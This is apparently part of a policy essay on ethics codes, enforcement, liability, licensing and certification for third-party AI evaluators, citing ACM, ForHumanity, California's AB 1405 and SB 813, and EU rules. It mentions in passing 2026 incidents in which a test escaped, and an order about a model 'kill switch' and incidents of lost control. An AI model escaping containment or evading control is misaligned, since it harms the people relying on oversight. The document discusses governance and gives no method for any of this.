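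Evaluators have more of a common aim than developers do, because they all need correct findings, whatever else they want. This aim is narrower than medicine's aim of health, which makes it easier to share, but unlike health it doesn't identify anyone whose interests the evaluator must serve. No general law requires evaluators to put a report's readers first, and their contract is usually with the developer. A code could create an ethical duty by stating that evaluators owe loyalty to the people who rely on their reports. Because an investor may hope for a reassuring report and a worried parent for a cautious one, that duty could only be to tell all of them the truth.

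Safety researchers share the aim of preventing harm, but this aim is broader and more open to dispute than the aim of finding things out. Those who work for developers also face the commercial pressures that Mittelstadt describes.

He argues that doctors have had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and have often revised their standards after terrible failures. AI developers come from many disciplines, may never see the people their decisions affect, and build systems that no single person fully understands. He wrote that the field had not yet had comparable moments that turned ethical obligations into specific duties.

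His point still largely holds for evaluators, although they now have some failures to learn from. The break-ins of 2026 showed the harm that can follow when a test escapes, and they lead fairly directly to duties on containment and notice. Responsibility is also easier to trace in evaluation than in development, because a report usually has named authors and a stated method. But a code written in response to a disaster may not change practice, as medicine found when the Nuremberg Code did not end the Tuskegee study. Evaluators will have norms only when colleagues criticize those who ignore the lessons of 2026.

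The third thing Mittelstadt finds missing from AI development is proven methods for putting principles into practice. Doctors at the bedside rely mostly on hospital policies, ethics committees and earlier cases, all tested and revised over many years, and seldom reason directly from principles. Mittelstadt adds that each step from a principle towards practice needs its own justification. Methods for building values into technology exist, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities, where delays for ethical reasons don't lose anyone money.

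Evaluators can turn principles into practice more easily than system designers can. "Be fair" could mean many incompatible things in the design of a lending system, but "tell readers how many attempts you made" means much the same to everyone. STREAM and AEF-1 already contain many requirements of this kind, though nobody appears to have shown that either one makes reports more accurate. Evaluators also lack a body of decided cases. They could start one cheaply by copying NSPE's ethics board, whose published collections covered about 200 opinions by the mid-1970s. Such a board would not need the power to punish anyone, but it would need evaluators willing to describe their problems with the names removed, which may be difficult in a field where everyone can guess which developer is involved.

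Mittelstadt's argument applies to evaluators most fully on accountability. A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, and the patient can sue. Computing societies can expel a member, but expulsion doesn't stop anyone from working, because programmers don't need a licence. People who test AI models don't need one either. A careless evaluator may lose contracts or reputation, but may keep both if the carelessness favours the developer.

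Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems first. Licensing of evaluators could similarly begin with those whose reports a law requires, such as those who perform the annual audits under Illinois' SB 315. But a licensing exam needs settled knowledge to test, and evaluators have little of it. An early exam could therefore cover only a few things, such as common errors, the handling of secrets, and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Licensing would also reduce the number of available evaluators, at least at first.

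He also warns that codes for professionals direct attention to unethical individuals and away from the organisations that employ them. NSPE takes a different view in a note to its code, which says the code applies to individuals whatever form their business takes, because real persons perform engineering services and set business policies. Each position fits part of an evaluator's work. The person who decides whether to leave a bad result out of a report should answer for that decision. But an organisation signs the contract that limits testing to four days or lets the developer veto publication, and often the person who writes the report had no say in those terms. An evaluators' code would therefore need both organisations and individuals as members, with organisations answering for the terms they accept and individuals for what they report.

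## Enforcement and its effect on conduct

A code may forbid evaluators from leaving unfavourable results out of published reports, but somebody has to take the complaint, obtain the evaluator's records, decide what happened and impose a penalty. For AI evaluators, obtaining the records is probably the hardest step, because the developer's confidentiality terms cover many of them.

### From complaint to appeal

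Under ACM's procedure as of August 2022, a complaint should cite the clause at issue, describe the facts and normally be filed within 180 days of the event. The chair of ACM's ethics committee can dismiss a complaint that lacks facts or seems to be in bad faith. Otherwise, ACM staff or committee members may interview both sides, read the documents they provide and recommend whether to proceed. The chair may then propose a penalty. A member who rejects it can have a hearing before the ACM Council or, if ACM offers it, before three randomly chosen Council members.

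The Council must find that a violation more likely than not occurred, and three-quarters of all its members must vote for any penalty. On a council of 16, five members who are absent or unconvinced would be enough to block a penalty, while a panel of three needs only two votes. The member then has 30 days to appeal. In 2022 ACM's president decided appeals alone. ACM also describes an Appeals Committee that decides appeals and expects them to include new material or other substantive information.

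The suspicious reader would first ask about standing, meaning who may complain and about whom. ACM's procedure is for complaints about its own members, so it doesn't cover an evaluator who never joined. Bucheli's code for ForHumanity's certified auditors lets the public report suspected violations by licensed firms as well as individuals. The IIA, a professional body for internal auditors, also takes complaints from anyone. An evaluators' association should do the same, because most people who rely on a report will never be members. But a developer could then use complaints to punish a critic, and cite confidentiality when the evaluator tries to respond. The association could refuse to hear a developer's complaint until the developer waives any confidentiality that would restrict the evaluator's defence.

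Investigation depends on access to records. ACM relies on what the two sides and the witnesses hand over. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) requires certifying firms to submit to periodic inspections of audit reports and working papers chosen by ForHumanity. These inspections can uncover an omission that no outsider would have known to complain about. A frontier evaluator might break its contract by showing such papers to a committee, so a code needs a clause that addresses this before the work starts: "An evaluator shall not sign an agreement that prevents it from showing its records, in confidence, to the association's ethics committee."

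Developers would reasonably object if the committee's members worked for rival companies or competing evaluators. ACM makes members with a conflict of interest step aside. In a field of a few dozen organisations, that rule might disqualify almost everyone, so an association would probably have to recruit some of the committee's members from accounting, medicine or the law.

ACM's timetable would also be slow for this field. ACM aims to finish the preliminary inquiry within six months. The member then gets at least 30 days' notice of a Council hearing and has 30 days to appeal, and the appeal may take another 60. If every stage takes its full time, the process lasts about ten months, and it ends 16 months after the event if the complaint arrived on the last permitted day. By then the developer may well have replaced the model. Scientific journals deal with a similar delay by publishing an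 "expression of concern" about an article under investigation. An evaluators' association could publish a similar notice once a preliminary inquiry had found grounds for a hearing, though this would hurt some evaluators who later turned out to be innocent.

NeurIPS has a faster but narrower procedure. Reviewers can flag a paper, ethics reviewers then advise on it, and the programme chairs decide whether it goes ahead.

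AEF-1 depends on evaluators' own disclosures, and the AI Evaluator Forum does not appear to have published a procedure for complaints about them. When Bak-Coleman found a gap in one of METR's disclosure checklists, he described it on his own website. Nobody had the job of deciding whether METR had met the standard's general condition on disclosing conflicts, so the question is still open.

| Body | Who can be accused | Heaviest penalty | Where enforcement stops |
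|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Its members | Expulsion | People who never joined; records that nobody hands over |
| NeurIPS | Authors and committee members | Refusal to let an author present the work | Work that nobody submits to the conference |
| ForHumanity | Certified auditors and licensed firms | A permanent bar | Evaluators who don't use its audit criteria |
| AEF-1 | Apparently nobody | Apparently none | The evaluator's own disclosure |

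### Penalties and who controls them

Publicizing a sanction takes an association little effort and can hurt an evaluator badly, because a report is of little use once readers distrust its author. ForHumanity posts sanctions on its website and may issue a press release. ACM may tell its members the result of a case but tries to keep the rest confidential. It tells participants to destroy their copies of the documents and can treat talking about the case as a further violation. Communications of the ACM reports that some people think a society so central to computing should reveal more. The IIA publishes summaries of its cases without names, which helps members see what conduct is prohibited but doesn't tell clients whom to avoid. An evaluators' association should probably name the evaluator whenever the misconduct affected a published report, but only after any appeal is over.

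Expulsion and loss of certification matter only if somebody outside the association cares about them. ForHumanity can suspend an auditor's credential or bar the auditor for life. When it bars a firm, the firm's directors may not be directors of any other licensed firm, which prevents them from starting again under a new name. But a frontier developer doesn't need a ForHumanity auditor. Developers could give an association's penalties more force by promising to hire only evaluators in good standing.

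Losing contracts is already a serious penalty for an evaluator, and the company under test controls it. NPR describes evaluators as facing a "lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess. A developer can punish an evaluator for a correct finding by declining to renew its contract, with no complaint or hearing. An association can't force a renewal, but it could ask members to report every engagement that ended after a critical finding. The association could then publish the number for each developer. With so few evaluations, the figures would prove little for some years, and evaluators who hoped to be invited back might not report.

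Only a state can take away the right to practise, and only where the law requires permission in the first place.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, also applies to people who belong to no association. ForHumanity's manual makes an auditor liable for a false assertion of compliance, but not a consultant who only helps the client prepare. It is much less clear whether a stranger who relied on a careless AI evaluation could sue. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue accountants for carelessly auditing a borrower's balance sheet, partly because accountants might then owe unlimited sums to people they had never dealt with. The court left them liable for fraud, and later courts have relaxed the rule on carelessness to varying degrees. Wider liability would give evaluators a strong reason to be careful, but one lawsuit could close a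 small nonprofit, and many evaluators would respond by writing conclusions too vague to be wrong.

None of these penalties corrects the report. ForHumanity lists nine grounds for withdrawing an audited company's certificate, and nearly all concern the company's own failings or legal troubles. Only the last, on fraud and misrepresentation, seems likely to cover a dishonest auditor. An evaluators' code should therefore require a published correction whenever a report is found to be misleading, whatever happens to the person who wrote it.

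### Duties that have become law

Lawmakers have begun to write some of the duties in evaluators' codes into law. On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1405, which requires auditors of AI systems to register, and SB 813, which creates an optional state credential for them. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, California is the first American state to regulate who may conduct AI audits.

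| Ethical duty | Law | Who has to comply | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse work if an interest would impair your judgement | AB 1405 | Anyone who conducts a covered audit in California | 2029 |
| Don't assess your own earlier work | AB 1405 | The same | 2029 |
| Keep people away from matters they recently managed for the client | AB 1405, for 12 months | The same | 2029 |
| Report results, failings and the limits of the work | AB 1405 | The same | 2029 |
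| Keep records that others can check | AB 1405, for at least ten years | Registered auditors | After registration |
| Disclose who funds you | SB 813 | Auditors with the state credential | At least 12 months after they receive it |
| Let an outsider audit your safety practices | Illinois' SB 315 | Large frontier developers | 2028 |
| Choose a qualified and independent evaluator | The EU's AI Code of Practice | Developers that sign it, with exceptions | In force; the scoring of evaluators is still a proposal |

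AB 1405's main independence rule is stricter than AEF-1's. It forbids an audit if any financial, business, employment or other interest "would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity". Read literally, this might ban nearly every paid audit, since an auditor who hopes for more work has a financial interest in a satisfied client. The legislature can hardly have meant that, so California's Government Operations Agency, which will run the registry, may have to specify how much repeat business an auditor may have.

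The rule on former staff covers only people who had "material responsibility" at the audited company for the subject of the audit, so it would probably not stop someone who left OpenAI's marketing department last month from auditing its safety controls. It also covers only past employment, though an evaluator negotiating for a job at the company would seem to have an employment interest under the general rule. Together, the two rules cover more of Bak-Coleman's examples than AEF-1's employment question does.

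Much of what frontier evaluators do may not be covered by the law. It covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. That probably includes a review of whether a developer follows the safety framework California already requires, but probably not a test of whether a model can write malware, unless the test is part of such a review. A code would still be the only source of most of these duties for work the law doesn't cover.

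An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its place on the registry, and the agency can refer the case to the state's attorney general. From 2029, an auditor that lost its registration would also lose the right to conduct covered audits in California, a penalty that no professional body for AI evaluators can impose.

Neither law requires a developer to buy an audit, but SB 813 gives it a reason to. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the fact that the developer had an audit under the statute is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the lawsuit. The law firm thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Some developers might then want a report mainly to show a judge, and would prefer an auditor who finds little. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that a badly designed assessment system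 could do more to protect AI companies than people. AB 1405 reduces the danger slightly by requiring each report to describe the audit's limitations, which the injured person's lawyer could cite in court.

SB 813 creates a credential for "Independent Verification Organizations". Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the measures used to assess them. Credentialed organizations must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, changes in their governance, and funding that bears on their independence. An auditor that does not accept these terms can register without the credential.

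On 18 September Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must publish the credential requirements by 1 May 2027. The law firm gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for opening the registry, so auditors would need to check the order itself. Newsom also convened experts to work with the agency on recommendations, which were due to him by 16 November 2026. The recommendations were to address whether the state's credentialed organisations should work inside frontier developers and verify their safety frameworks and risk assessments. They were also to address a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models and wider reporting of incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. If California adopted the first idea, embedding evaluators would no longer depend on pledges such as those Amodei and Altman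 made.

California's laws specify who may audit, while Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an outside audit every year from 2028. A company can't avoid this duty by declining to sign a code of practice. The law also guarantees auditors some work, which should make it a little easier for them to refuse a bad contract, although the developer still pays them.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable general-purpose models, is developing a way to score outside evaluators. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published a report on the meeting that October. Evaluators should know the subject, have the skills to test for systemic risks, and be free of the developer's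 managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence, and the AI Office says its views may still change.

If the AI Office added the scores together, a highly skilled evaluator could make up for close ties to the developer. Requiring a minimum score on each criterion would prevent this. A poor score would only make an evaluator less useful to hire, while the legal penalty would fall on the developer. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

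European rules may also turn one of the Forum's demands on developers into law. The AI Act lets the Commission access a model to evaluate it, through the interface that customers' software uses or by further technical means, including source code. Draft rules would add the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, welcomed this, partly because clear wording reduces the risk of long legal battles. The draft would give the Commission a right to much the same access as the Forum's letter asks for, but an evaluator working under an ordinary contract with the developer would still have to negotiate for it.

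### Whether codes change what people do

The most direct test of a computing code found no effect on ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that called for an ethical decision. They told only some of the participants to consider the ACM code. This instruction made no significant difference to the answers on any scenario, among either the students or the professionals.

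This is fairly strong evidence that showing people a code once does little, but weaker evidence that codes do nothing. If the 168 participants were split evenly, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations, and could easily have missed a smaller one. The participants also decided on paper, with no colleagues, clients or penalties. Much of the case for an evaluators' code is that it helps people refuse bad terms together, which an experiment on individuals can't test.

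Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010) distinguished having a code of conduct from enforcing it in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, a meta-analysis of more than 30 years of research on unethical choices at work. They found no detectable effect from merely having a code, but enforcement was associated with markedly fewer unethical choices.

The finding favours enforcement, but it is a correlation. Companies that enforce their codes may also have more honest managers or hire more careful people. The research measured intentions as well as behaviour, and people don't always do what they say they would. It also concerned employers' codes, and employers see their staff every day and can dismiss them, whereas a professional association sees very little of what its members do. This is a reason for the organisations that employ evaluators to do much of the enforcing. A code could require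 each member organisation to investigate breaches by its own staff and report the number to the association every year. If an organisation reported none for ten years, either its staff would be behaving very well or it would be failing to look for breaches.

Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed 79 studies of company codes in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008) and found very mixed results. About 35% of the studies reported that codes worked, 16% found a weak relationship, 33% found no significant relationship and 14% had mixed findings. The remaining study found that a code made things worse. This count gives poor studies the same weight as good ones, but the spread is roughly what one would expect if a code's effect depended mostly on what an organisation did with it.

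The best evidence on how people behave in work like an evaluator's comes from pollution auditors in Gujarat. They reported far more truthfully after a change in who chose, paid and checked them, and the improvement did not require a new code of ethics.

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 sets of AI guidelines, asked whether they affect decisions in the field, and concluded, "No, most often not." He argues that ethics has only weak means of enforcement, such as reputational damage or loss of membership in a professional body. In his view, this weakness is part of its appeal to companies, which can use guidelines to suggest to legislators that an industry can govern itself. Nearly 80% of the guidelines covered accountability, privacy and fairness, for which engineers can offer technical fixes. Only two of the 21 discussed protecting whistleblowers.

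Hagendorff's comparison shows what the guidelines contain. It did not measure anyone's behaviour, and he says he approaches the question of their effect theoretically, so it adds little evidence to McNamara's experiment. Events in September 2026 only partly support his political argument. The White House accord fits it well, since the companies offered voluntary steps and, as NPR reported, the document signalled no government regulation for now. But California passed two laws on auditors that month, adopting several duties that professions had first written for themselves. Voluntary codes can therefore provide wording for legislation as well as delay it. An evaluators' association could reduce the risk of delay by stating in its code that the code is no substitute for legislation.

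### Certifying evaluators

An association that certified practitioners could enforce its code by withdrawing certification. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) examine whether certification would also improve the work. They interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance (the broader term for measuring and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is), model evaluation, technical standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that a professional needs technical knowledge, fluency in the law and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each is needed, how to apply it, and who should issue certificates. The paper concludes that certification is "not a silver bullet".

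Fifteen interviews are enough to identify disagreements but not to measure how common they are, and the study did not compare the work of certified and uncertified evaluators. Certification could plausibly help outsiders tell a trained evaluator from a firm that merely advertises AI audits. It could also make a code easier to enforce, since evaluators would have to accept the code to be certified.

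Groves and her colleagues recommend separate certification tracks because assessing AI in finance takes different skills from assessing it in social media. The same reasoning applies to frontier models, where a track in biological risks would have little in common with one in hacking. A single certificate for "AI evaluation" would suggest that its holder could assess both.

They also recommend that standards, training and certification show how assurance supports clients' business priorities as well as accountability, which fits less comfortably with a code of ethics. Showing a business benefit may be the only way to attract clients where no law requires an audit. But an evaluator who sells a test as good for business leads the client to expect a benefit that an honest report may not bring. Certification should therefore test whether candidates know what to do when the findings conflict with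 a client's priorities.

Certification also creates a barrier to entry, though ForHumanity's is fairly low. Anyone can take its courses online, and a student who scores at least 70% on the quizzes may sit a supervised closed-book exam. Certification requires a fee, and auditors have to keep up their training. Frontier evaluators would probably need a more demanding scheme. A harder exam and higher fees would most burden people who already struggle to get access, such as the African teams that Adan and colleagues studied. They would also exclude some people who test models well but have no interest in exams.

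Established firms may help set the barriers. A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025) is a statement by workshop participants who want AI auditing to become a recognised discipline. A-LIGN sells compliance audits, and one of its vice-presidents leads the group that wrote the body of knowledge for the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Experienced auditors are the obvious people to write a body of knowledge, but they also have a reason to define competence as what their own firms already do. California's law has a similar bias, because it treats licensed accountants in good standing as meeting some of its independence and reporting requirements. An accounting firm with little experience of AI may therefore find registration easier than a specialist laboratory.

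Barriers to entry have some merit, because certified evaluators, like licensed engineers, would have something to lose if they accepted terms that a colleague had refused. But if the barriers left only two or three evaluators for each kind of risk, an association might hesitate to suspend any of them. A cheap first certificate, with harder ones only for work that involves dangerous material or deep access, would keep more people in the field.

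The other risk is minimal compliance. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do as little as possible when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to get support for deeper changes. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies that test voluntarily and for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both may be right, since a legal duty probably improves the worst tests but gives everyone else a reason to do only the minimum.

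Minimal compliance is easiest when a rule requires only that a document exist. An evaluator can keep records for ten years, as California requires, and still have recorded very little. Inspectors who read the working papers could notice this, as could rival evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. If the tests are confidential, a second evaluator bound by the same secrecy terms could judge them.

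Whoever issues the certificates needs to be independent too. ForHumanity writes the audit criteria, trains and examines the auditors, licenses the firms and disciplines both. It also collects licence fees from firms that earn revenue from its schemes, so it would lose money by barring a busy firm. Its ethics committee tells the person it has punished whether an appeal is available. Nothing suggests that ForHumanity has misused these powers, but an association for frontier evaluators would do better to leave exams and appeals to people who don't depend on its income.
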